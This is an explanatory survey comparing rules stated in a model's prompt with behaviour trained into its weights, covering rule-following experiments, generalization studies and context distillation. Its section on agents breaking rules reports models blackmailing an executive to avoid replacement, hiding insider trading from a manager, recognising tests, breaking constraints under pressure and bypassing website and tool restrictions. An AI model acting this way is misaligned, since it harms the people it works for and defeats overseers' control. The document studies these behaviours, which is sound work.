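Misleading advice can also hurt performance when the correct information is available. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models had to find their way to a target. Command A and GPT-4.1-mini reached fewer targets when the prompt added wrong directions to a full map than when they had the map alone. This happened when the wrong route diverged from the right one at the first step, but the wrong directions tended to help when the two routes began the same way. The maps also differed between these cases, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

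An instruction can also make a model more responsive to results. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, but only one group worked at a time. During a 90-turn session, the working group changed without warning, and failed calls returned only a failure message. In control sessions the working group stayed the same, which shows how often agents pick the wrong tools even without a change.

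| Model | Turns that missed the working tools: no change | Turns that missed the working tools: change to a new group | Accuracy with the usual prompt | Accuracy with an instruction to switch after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 13% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 34% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0% | 39% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 57% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

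The extra instruction told the agent to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. It greatly raised the accuracy of the two more capable models and barely helped the others. For GPT-5.5, it mainly stopped the model from calling other groups as well as the right one. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 usually found the right group and completed 87% of its tasks after the first change to a new group. The extra calls lowered its accuracy score, which multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group after each change, so the gain looks more dramatic than it is.

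The result fits the small experiment in which Shimoff and Matthews told students to work out how to earn the most points. But the instruction helps only if the model can apply it. With MiMo, the share of turns that missed a newly working group rose from 34% to 44% across the sessions compared.

### Agents that break the rule

The best-known tests of models that act against their instructions are the agentic misalignment tests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2025. Anthropic placed models in fictional companies as agents with access to email. One scenario tests whether the agent resorts to blackmail after it reads that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96%. Anthropic later said that other scenarios involved corporate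 espionage and murder. Explicit prohibitions in the prompt made the harmful actions less frequent but did not eliminate them.

So the wording of the prompt mattered, but it wasn't enough. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour. It is hard to know, though, how well the scenarios predict real conduct. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes the model and its safety tests and is quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results on three such scenarios because the model often wrote that it might be in a test. A low rate of blackmail may then mean that the model recognised the test, and a high rate in an older model may have arisen partly because the story seemed to call for blackmail.

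*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure from its manager. The model made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasons from the manager. Strong prohibitions in the system prompt had a similarly limited effect, reducing the deception without ending it.

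Okamoto and colleagues ran a less dramatic test, closer to the shop's refund limit. They had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to care about cost and delivery times. An employee asked for toner cartridges. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. The system prompt mentioned a state regulation on such purchases, but the regulation's wording and penalty varied. The percentages show how often the models chose a certified vendor.

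| What the prompt said about the regulation | Average of the twelve models | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| It requires certified vendors; no fine mentioned | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| It requires certified vendors; audit unlikely, fine of $2,400 | 84% | 100% | 34% |
| It covers purchases of this size; no fine mentioned | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| It is not mandatory; audit likely, fine of $7,200 | 73% | 68% | 18% |

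When the rule carried no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, although the certified toner cost nearly twice as much. Adding a small fine lowered compliance in seven models. The fine equals the 2,400 dollars that the company saves by breaking the rule, so any chance of escaping the audit makes breaking it cheaper on average. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The fine seems to lead models to treat breaking the rule as something the company can pay for rather than something it must not do.

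Five models, however, stayed at 100% with the small fine. The lower compliance with the neutral wording is also hard to interpret. That wording, as quoted in the paper, says that the state has enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases above 1,000 dollars, but doesn't say what the regulation requires. Some models may therefore have failed to comply because they lacked information, rather than because they disregarded the rule. And a model that picks an uncertified vendor after reading that certification isn't mandatory hasn't broken a rule.

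In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the regulation appeared in the model's stated reasoning, but the model still recommended an uncertified vendor, so most of the violations don't look like forgetting. For a developer, this is better than silent rule-breaking because anyone who reads the reasoning can see what happened. Compliance also fell sharply when a manager authorised an exception or an employee pleaded a tight budget.

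*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) tested agents on tasks that are hard or impossible to complete within the rules. For example, an agent had to arrange a trip under a strict ban on air travel when only a flight would arrive in time. In some tasks, the right response was to explain that no permitted plan existed. GPT-4o's adherence to its constraints was only 0.711 under low pressure and fell to 0.545 under high pressure, while its task success rose from 0.609 to 0.690.

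The researchers represent the choice with a formula. In simplified form, the agent picks the action a with the lowest value of

L(a) = P × p(failure | a) + λ × [a breaks a rule],

where P is the pressure to finish, λ is the penalty for breaking a rule, and the bracket equals 1 if a breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. They conclude that rule-breaking wins once P exceeds λ. Strictly, that holds only if obeying is certain to fail and disobeying is certain to succeed. In general, breaking the rule wins when P × [p(failure | obey) − p(failure | break)] is greater than λ. Jiang and colleagues present the mathematics as a conceptual summary, and their experiments don't measure P or λ. They also report that more capable models gave more elaborate justifications for violations, but GPT-4o did the scoring and was one of the models tested.

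Models sometimes violate rules without an incentive to do so. In an earlier paper, *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) took a travel-planning benchmark and either extended the sessions beyond 50 steps or made the tools unreliable. Both changes led models to satisfy fewer constraints, although neither was meant to make breaking them more attractive. Compliance fell more for requirements the user had stated, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones. An agent may lose track of a rule in a long session, and counting violations alone can't distinguish this from a decision to break the rule.

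There is less evidence from outside designed scenarios. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, ran commands on a server, or bypassed restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

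These cases show that agents sometimes work around barriers even when nobody has written a scenario to tempt them. They are weaker evidence about stated rules, because a technical restriction on a website or tool differs from a prompt that forbids bypassing it. A collection of incidents also can't show how often agents met similar barriers and stopped.

### Rigid about advice, lax about prohibitions

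The difference between advice and prohibitions doesn't seem to explain the contrast. The sentence about Sam gives information, while "requires certified vendors" gives an order, and the toner experiment suggests that orders have a stronger effect. When nobody mentioned a fine, average compliance was 98% with the order and 70% with the neutral statement. If the form of the sentence were decisive, models should therefore be more rigid about prohibitions than about tips.

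Whether the rule conflicts with the assigned task explains more. The tip about Sam tells the model how to win, which is its assigned goal, so following the tip seems the same as pursuing the goal until the tip stops working. The ban on flights, by contrast, prevents the agent from doing what the user asked. In terms of the formula, choosing Alex breaks no rule, so λ has no effect, and the model keeps choosing Sam because its estimate of which opponent is weaker is out of date. The travel agent may already know which plan would work. On this account, both the model that chooses Sam and the agent that books the flight are taking the route to the goal that the context makes most obvious.

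However, a conflict between a rule and another goal isn't enough by itself to make most models break the rule. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, the certified toner was expensive in every condition, and the assistant always had instructions to care about cost. Most models still obeyed a plain order until the prompt added another consideration, such as a small fine or a manager's permission.

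A third difference is whether the prompt states the new incentive or the model has to infer it. The small fine is stated in a sentence, so a model can take it into account at once. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the model isn't told that Sam has improved and has to work this out from a run of losses that could be bad luck. Models seem better at using a stated consequence than at inferring one from a list of results. But they may fail to use even a stated one. The small agents in *Feedback That Backfires* repeated an action despite an explicit error message.

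An experiment could separate these explanations by exchanging the features of the two tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, the prompt for trial 41 could say that Sam has been practising. If models then switch to Alex at once, the problem was inference. In the purchasing task, the assistant could make 80 purchases without being told about the fine in the prompt, and see the audit results in its context. If an assistant that gives in to a described fine ignores the same fine when it has to learn about it from audit results, the difference again lies in how it gets the information. A third version could turn the tip into a prohibition by forbidding the model to play Alex, with the payoffs unchanged.

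The contrast may also be partly due to the studies testing mostly different models. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash appear in both the rock-paper-scissors study and the toner study, and each behaved fairly consistently. Grok hardly adjusted when the tip became bad advice, and it obeyed the plain order despite the small fine. Gemini adjusted more to the reversal, and its compliance fell the most of any model when the fine appeared. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but responsiveness to changed incentives could be a fairly general trait that helps in one setting and hurts in the other. A shop that wants its model to respond to the bank's fees might then get one that also gives in more easily to a customer with a persuasive story.

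### The missing trained model

None of these studies includes a matched model trained to behave the same way without the rule in its prompt. They can show that a sentence in the prompt makes a model more persistent, or that a prohibition fails under pressure, but not whether a trained-in disposition would have done better or worse.

The nearest comparison is between Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of it that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on a bandit task with no stated rule. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after 50 trials. Each model played 32 games.

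Centaur adapted less to the switch than Llama did. In some games it kept choosing the old option to the end, and in others it chose between the two seemingly at random. Yet Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice of a simulated player that did adapt, and its training data had included a task with several reversals.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a simple model that usually repeats the previous choice. Even a player who adapts well repeats the last choice on most trials, so predicting a repeat is usually right. When the same model makes the choices itself, it repeats them indefinitely. Supervised fine-tuning likewise rewards prediction, and a model can predict well without learning to respond to losses. The two models compared received the same prompts but different training, so the comparison does bear on whether the behavior comes from the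 prompt or the weights. It suggests that persistence after a reversal doesn't require a stated rule and that training on examples can increase it.

Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model on games in which players choose Sam, giving another copy the tip, and leaving a third alone. All three would then play the same 80 trials. The trained copy would have to choose Sam about as often as the prompted copy before the reversal, because otherwise the two would start the second block with different records of wins and losses. The researchers would also have to decide whether to include reversals in the training games. Without reversals, the copy may learn always to choose Sam, but with them it may learn to follow the results.

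## How the same information generalizes from the prompt and from training

Several research groups have made the matched comparison that the rock-paper-scissors and purchasing studies lack, though mostly with facts and patterns rather than rules of conduct. They put information into a model's prompt, fine-tune another copy on the same information, and ask both copies about cases that the information implies but does not state. If the information has the same form in both places, the comparison tests whether it generalizes differently from the prompt than from training.

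### Generalizing by rule or by example

Suppose a learner sees a blue circle and a blue square, both labelled "dax", and a red square labelled "wug", and then has to label a red circle. In rule-based generalization, the learner looks for the simplest rule that accounts for the known labels. Colour alone accounts for them, so the learner answers "wug". In exemplar-based generalization, the learner compares the red circle with each known example on all its features. The red circle has the same shape as one dax and the same colour as the wug, so the learner picks each label about half the time.

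The learner infers this sort of rule from examples instead of being told it. In the shop's case, clerks might have refused large refunds to one new customer and one regular, but granted a small refund to a regular. If a new customer then asks for a small refund, a model that has learned to decide by amount will grant it, while a model that compares the request with past cases could grant or refuse it. The rule-based answer is better only if the clerks were deciding by amount.

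Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), using small transformers trained from scratch on items made of numbers. To test generalization from weights, they kept each item's label the same throughout training, so the model had to memorize it. To test generalization from context, they first trained a model on sequences in which the labels changed at random, so it had to read them off the examples in each sequence. On the combination that neither model had seen, the one using its weights always followed the rule, while the one using its context split evenly between the two labels.

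Models trained on ordinary language behaved differently. The researchers gave a language model with 70 billion parameters a prompt with colour words, shape words and nonsense labels. Because the model already preferred to sort by colour, they compared its answers with a control in which colour and shape predicted the labels equally well. Relative to the control, the model markedly favoured whichever feature was predictive, though it didn't follow the rule every time. This shift was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters and hardly present in one with 1 billion.

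Chan and colleagues did not fine-tune the language models, so they could compare generalization from the prompt and from training only in the small transformers. They showed that training could change the small transformers' reliance on examples. After training on sequences that could be solved only by finding a rule, a small transformer generalized by rule from its context too. How a model uses its prompt therefore depends on its earlier training, just as its obedience to instructions does.

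### Reversals and syllogisms

The more recent work uses large models and statements in words. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, invented sets of facts that no model could have been trained on before. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set or placed the whole set in its prompt, or an eighth of the documents for the largest sets. They then checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

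| Material | What the model received | What the test asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | A name followed by a description, such as the director of a certain film | Which name fits the description | Prompt almost always right, fine-tuning almost always wrong |
| Nonsense comparisons | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
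| Nonsense syllogisms | "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | How troff and yomp are related | Prompt much better, fine-tuning somewhat above chance |
| An invented hierarchy of 110 categories | Short encyclopedia-style articles | Reversed facts and deductions | Prompt moderately better, fine-tuning above chance even on reversals |

The celebrity result makes fine-tuning look worse than it is. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero when choosing among four names, although random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the model always favored names it had been trained to produce in that position. Its score reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

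The comparison of femp and glon is simple enough to work through by hand. Fine-tuning makes each word of a training sentence more probable given the words before it. Leaving out the introductory phrase, it therefore raises this sum:

log p(femp) + log p(are more dangerous than | femp) + log p(glon | femp are more dangerous than)

At test time, the sentence begins with "glon are", and the model has to prefer "less dangerous than femp" to "more dangerous than femp". The relevant quantity is

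log p(less dangerous than femp | glon are) − log p(more dangerous than femp | glon are).

Neither term appears in the first sum, where "glon" comes last and so isn't used to predict any other word. Training on the sentence therefore doesn't directly train the model to give the right answer. It could even make the wrong answer more likely, because it trains the model to put "more" before "dangerous".

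If the original sentence is in the prompt, the same test becomes a comparison between

p(less dangerous than femp | femp are more dangerous than glon. glon are)

and the corresponding probability for "more". Attention can now draw on both names and the direction of the comparison. From its earlier training, the model already knows that if one thing is more dangerous than another, the second is less dangerous than the first. It can apply this general knowledge to the sentence in front of it. The fine-tuned model has the same general knowledge, but the particular fact is stored in a form that only the original wording readily brings out.

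A follow-up paper, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), relates this failure to old experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were hungry later, they hurried to the food, so they must have learned where it was while they had no use for it. The paper argues that fine-tuning rarely produces this kind of learning. On this view, a model stores what helps with the training task and uses it later only when something in the new task triggers its recall. Transcripts of refused refunds might therefore teach the shop's model to refuse without enabling it to tell a supervisor what its limit is.

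### Where fine-tuning does better

Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be relying on association more than logic. When the training articles gave only one fact about a category, fine-tuning and prompting both did poorly, and prompting had little advantage.

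The prompt's advantage also depends on the model and the material. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the larger model much worse at using a long prompt. In another test, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. The prompt worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but adding more improved the results of fine-tuning while hardly changing those of the prompt.

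The researchers improve fine-tuning by first putting the training material into a model's prompt and asking the model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. From "trillips are taller than zax", for instance, it can produce "zax are shorter than trillips". They then add these sentences to the fine-tuning data. The reversed sentences supply the term missing from the sum above, which starts with the second name. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as putting the original material in the prompt on the celebrities and often did better elsewhere, even on rephrased versions of the original facts.

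This moves the inference to an earlier stage, when the fact is still in a prompt, but doesn't make the fine-tuned model better at reversing facts in general. Someone also has to decide which kinds of consequence to generate, which is hard without knowing what questions will come up. *Latent learning* instead explores searching the training material for a relevant item when a question arrives and putting it back into the context. Lampinen and colleagues set up the search so that it always found the right item, and this improved performance on many of the tasks where weights alone failed. For the shop, this would mean showing the model a few relevant past chats or the refund policy itself, which is partly a return to a prompted model.

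### When the new cases resemble the old ones

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Ghosh, Das and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about fine-tuning. They taught models artificial languages made of strings of digits, which were generated by a grammar. At the grammar's lowest level, for example, one kind of block becomes either 3 1 or 1 2 3, with equal probability, and the rules above it arrange such blocks into larger ones. The models received sample strings with no explanation and had to infer the pattern.

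For a fair comparison, the researchers required a task defined precisely enough to make clear which cases are new. The model must not have seen the task before, and its performance must not depend on how an instruction is worded. Both methods must get the same examples, and each must use the settings that work best for it. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50 passes through the data, and the prompted model could see its examples repeated up to 16 times.

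The third condition is that the score compares probabilities within each model, because a fine-tuned model and a prompted one may give the same correct string different probabilities for reasons unrelated to how well each has learned the language. The researchers measured the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen correct string a higher probability than a randomly chosen string with a single mistake. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

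The experiments covered 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning raised every model's score above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more, with average scores for up to 32 examples ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. Given equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language, though prompting came close in a few models. Prompting was also more sensitive to the symbols used, and did worst with tokens that models had rarely seen in their original training.

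The advantage disappeared when the researchers tested the models on languages with one to five of the grammar's rules changed, for instance by replacing 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. Fine-tuned and prompted models performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

### Why the studies may disagree

Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the earlier disagreement to unfair comparisons. Some studies that favoured prompting had fine-tuned for only one or a few passes through the data, while some that favoured fine-tuning had used different models or unequal numbers of examples. These objections apply less to the work on reversals, where Lampinen and colleagues used the same model and largely the same facts for both methods, trained for hundreds of steps, and scored right answers against wrong ones. However, they relied on a written instruction and tested only one family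 of models.

A better explanation is probably that the studies test different kinds of new cases. A new string from a familiar language has the same regularities as hundreds of training strings, and fine-tuning is good at learning regularities that many examples share. The results on invented mathematical procedures fit this explanation, since more examples helped fine-tuning but not prompting. A reversed fact follows from a single sentence, but the reversed form may never appear in training, so repeating the original sentence doesn't help.

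Unlike a reversed fact, an altered language can't be deduced from the original, because the original strings contain no clue about which rule the experimenters will change. The tie between fine-tuning and prompting on altered languages is therefore weak evidence about whether fine-tuning is as good as prompting at drawing conclusions. It also may not hold for ordinary language. When Ghosh and colleagues tried a standard task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning did better than prompting on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. They attribute this to vague boundaries between the kinds of text and the possibility that some models had already seen the data, but the tie could also be peculiar to artificial grammars.

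Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a formula that covers both methods. They measure the value of information by how much it reduces the surprise of the correct answer, in bits, where one bit corresponds to a doubling of the answer's probability. On average,

bits saved = bits stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair is the gain from learning what answers generally look like, which even an irrelevant example can provide. Decoding loss is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best one it could make from what it has stored. The failed reversal looks like a decoding loss. If the fine-tuned model can complete the original sentence, it has evidently stored the fact about femp and glon, but it can't use that fact in the reverse direction.

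The formula doesn't favour either method in general, and each was chosen in some of the researchers' tests. On data about air pressure around wing sections, their procedure chose a trained model over one that learned from examples in its context when 128 designs were available. With only 32 designs, it chose the in-context model in two runs out of three. Their language-model tests of the two methods used GPT-2, which is small and old, so they don't establish what a current assistant would do with a page of policy.

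### From knowledge to conduct

All of these studies measure knowledge, scoring how often the model answers questions correctly. Following a refund limit takes some of the same ability. To refuse a 160-dollar refund, a model has to apply a general statement to a particular case, as in a syllogism. The results therefore give some reason to expect that a model will handle requests that call for inference better when the limit is in the prompt, and will handle requests like those in the transcripts more reliably when it has been trained extensively.

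But a model that can work out what a rule implies may still not act on it. Some of the students Shimoff and Matthews tested wrote down the correct way to earn points but kept pressing as before. Training a model to act differently may also have side effects. Training it to refuse refunds might make it ruder, whereas it can learn a fact, such as that glon are less dangerous than femp, without becoming ruder. Studies of conduct therefore have to measure how often the intended behaviour appears and check for other changes.

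### A value in the prompt, in the weights or in both

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting models to express a value such as honesty, fairness or humour. The first was a system prompt that told the model to express the value. The second was training on pairs of answers to the same request, only one of which showed the value, to make that answer more likely than the other. The third used both, adding the system prompt only after training.

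The researchers did this for 15 values in eight versions of three open models. Some were base models, trained only to predict text. Others had also learned from demonstrations, and the "instruct" versions had further training as assistants. Each model then wrote 6,360 short texts, such as essays and poems, on political issues, and another language model listed the values it found in them. The table gives the percentage of texts that expressed the intended value, averaged over the 15 values.

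| Model | Neither | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1, demonstrations | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2, demonstrations | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1, instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
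| Mistral, instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

In the models already trained as assistants, the instruction alone added 13 to 51 percentage points, while training alone added less than two. Combining training with the instruction added another three to six points. In the base models, the instruction alone had no effect, training alone had a small one, and the combination had a far larger effect than the sum of the two. The training data consisted of answers to users' requests, so it probably taught the base models to act on a prompt. These results are direct evidence that how much a stated rule affects behavior depends on the model's weights.

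The table doesn't show that prompts are generally stronger than training. The instruction named the value, whereas the training pairs only illustrated it, so the study compares a description in the prompt with examples in training, rather than varying one factor at a time. An instruction to be fair may also lead a model to write about fairness explicitly, which another model can easily spot. The training itself could have been stronger. A setting called β controls how strongly the method holds the trained model to its original behaviour. With training and prompt combined, lowering β from 0.1, the value used for the table, to 0.01 raised the share of texts expressing fairness from 47% to 82%, and creativity from 22% to 51%.

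The labels are also imperfect. Human annotators who checked a sample of the training answers found the intended value in about 77% of them, but in only 38% of those meant to show empathy. Arora and colleagues think annotators tend not to notice empathy because they expect it from any assistant.

Encouraging one value brought out others. Models steered towards creativity also expressed innovation, those steered towards justice expressed fairness, and those steered towards honesty expressed respect and transparency. Steering an assistant towards deception mostly failed, and the values it then expressed most often were transparency and accountability. This suggests that earlier safety training can outweigh both a new instruction and a modest amount of new training.

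Some of the side effects were harder to foresee. Steering towards creativity made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and the drop was larger than for violence or deception. Steering towards empathy, honesty or respect for the law increased refusals. All 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and more validating of the user, which the researchers regard as a step towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The researchers measured these side effects in models that had both the training and the instruction, so it is unclear which of the two was responsible.

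### The same instruction with a different side effect

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 answers from real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them. The models' error rate on questions about facts, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 when the user had stated a false belief. Fine-tuning two of the models on cold versions of the same answers caused little or no increase in errors, so the warmth seems to be responsible rather than fine-tuning itself.

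The researchers also gave two of the original models a system prompt containing the instructions used to produce the warm rewrites. Errors rose again, by up to 12 points for one model and 14 for the other when users stated false beliefs, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. This comes closer to comparing prompting with training than the study of 15 values does, because both versions were based on the same description. But the fine-tuned models were trained on examples written to fit that description, while the prompted models were given the description itself.

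Training had the stronger effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the opposite of what Arora and colleagues found. The two results may not conflict, because Ibrahim and colleagues were comparing an unwanted side effect, and they trained until the models' warmth had nearly stopped increasing. The prompt may have done less damage only because it made the answers less warm. To find out which route has worse side effects, researchers would have to adjust the prompt and the training to produce the same amount of warmth, then compare the errors.

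### Statements in the training data that conflict with examples

*Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) compares the effects of descriptions and examples when a model is trained on both. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on demonstrations in which an assistant refused every question about a medical problem but helped with broken household objects. They left a few body parts out of the demonstrations. For some of these, they added plain statements to the training data, in up to 200 phrasings, that the assistant should answer questions about that body part. These statements conflicted with the pattern of refusals in the demonstrations.

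The model mostly followed the examples rather than the statements. A model trained on demonstrations alone typically gave a 1% probability to "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a medical question. Adding the statements shifted the log-odds of "Sure" versus "Sorry" by 0.58 nats in the direction they described, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a probability of 1% would become roughly 1.8% (the paper gives 3%). The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small for users to notice.

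A second task, about knowledge, tested larger models. The demonstrations were profiles of teachers, in which 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women, or the reverse. Statements then contradicted this pattern for a country that the profiles left out, for example that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. In GPT-3, the shift towards the statement was 0.31 nats for a version with 0.4 billion parameters and 0.52 for one with 175 billion, a small increase for a model more than 400 times as large. Llama 2 shifted more, by 1.46 nats in its smaller version and 0.99 in its larger one. If a model starts with a 20% probability that an Italian teacher is a woman, a shift of 0.52 nats raises it to about 30%, and 1.46 nats to about 52%. A model that fully reflected the statements would be at around 90%.

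Simple word association can't explain the whole effect. The effect weakened but persisted when the test named a capital city instead of the country, and when the statements didn't use the words "male" and "female" that appeared in the profiles. It therefore partly reflects inference from the statements, but the statements had much less influence than the examples.

The failed reversals suggest that one reason is the difference in format. The statements had no question before them, while the demonstrations had exactly the form of the test, so training on the demonstrations directly changed the probabilities that the test measured. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues cite this experiment among the cases where models use facts from elsewhere in their training, and note that such effects are usually small. Meinke and Evans didn't put the same statement in the prompt, so we can't tell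 from this experiment whether the model would have followed it there.

Descriptions may have more effect when the examples support them, as in the policy experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the paraphrases described the same behaviour that the transcripts showed.

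## Context distillation: training a model to act as if it had been given an instruction

In context distillation, one copy of a model answers requests with an instruction in its prompt, and developers train another copy to give the same answers without seeing the instruction. The examples are bound to agree with the instruction because it produced them. The method is the most direct way to turn a stated rule into a trained-in disposition that is supposed to match it.

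Both copies' behavior comes from the same instruction, so comparing them mainly tests the difference between putting an instruction in the prompt and training it into the weights. But the second copy is trained only on the answers that the instruction led to, not on the instruction itself, so a difference between the copies could also come from learning by example.

### Teacher and student

Researchers call the copy that sees the instruction the teacher and the other one the student. To distil its refund limit, the shop would:

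1. Collect many customer requests, without answers.
2. Give the teacher the limit and one of the requests, and record the probability it assigns to each possible next token as an answer unfolds.
3. Give the student the same request and the same partial answer, but not the limit, and record its probabilities.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. Repeat with other requests, then use the student without the limit in its prompt.

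In the standard version, the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and only the student's change.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, point out that training on a single request risks overfitting, so developers usually have a language model generate many. *RoDeL* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model writes the questions using only the source text. Because the teacher supplies the answers, the shop could include a request from the customer it charged twice for a kettle without first deciding how to handle it. The teacher would interpret the wording of the limit, and the student would learn that interpretation.

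The student must not see the instruction during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, tried leaving a policy in the prompt during training and removing it afterwards, and the model's performance was close to random. In *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), agents learned improved actions that the researchers had obtained with the help of notes written in hindsight. Agents trained without the notes in view did better on both tasks than agents trained on the same actions with the notes left in. Presumably a model that can read the instruction has little need to store it. (Inoculation prompting exploits a similar effect to keep an unwanted behaviour from carrying over.)

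Training the model on the text of the instruction isn't enough either. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) illustrate why in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 straight away, although it soon picks up the pattern if the counting continues. Fine-tuning on a text teaches a model to produce similar text, while prompting makes it respond to the text. Similarly, fine-tuning on the sentence "Never refund more than 100 dollars" might mainly make a model more likely to write that sentence.

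### The loss

In the notation used earlier, the teacher answers according to p(y | x, c; w₀) and the student according to p(y | x; w). Training adjusts w to reduce the average gap between them:

L(w) = average over requests x of KL( p(y | x, c; w₀), p(y | x; w) )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

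KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, because the first set of probabilities supplies the weights in the sum. Forward KL puts the teacher first, as in the loss above, while reverse KL puts the student first.

Suppose there are only two possible answers to a request for 130 dollars, refusing and paying. The teacher refuses with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.2. Then

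KL(student, teacher) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats

KL(teacher, student) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.35 − 0.21 = 1.15 nats

Most of the reverse KL comes from the student often paying when the teacher rarely would. If training raises the student's probability of refusing to 0.6, the reverse KL falls to 0.31 and the forward KL to 0.23. Both reach zero at 0.9, where the student's probability matches the teacher's.

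The direction matters more when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher usually either offers store credit or passes the customer to a supervisor, and training can produce only one of two imperfect students.

| | Store credit | Supervisor | Pays in full | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Broad student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
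| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, even though that student breaks the limit a third of the time, because it heavily penalises a student for rarely giving an answer that the teacher often gives. Reverse KL favours the narrow student because it penalises a student for giving answers that the teacher would rarely give. For a prohibition like the refund limit, the narrow student's mistake is clearly less serious.

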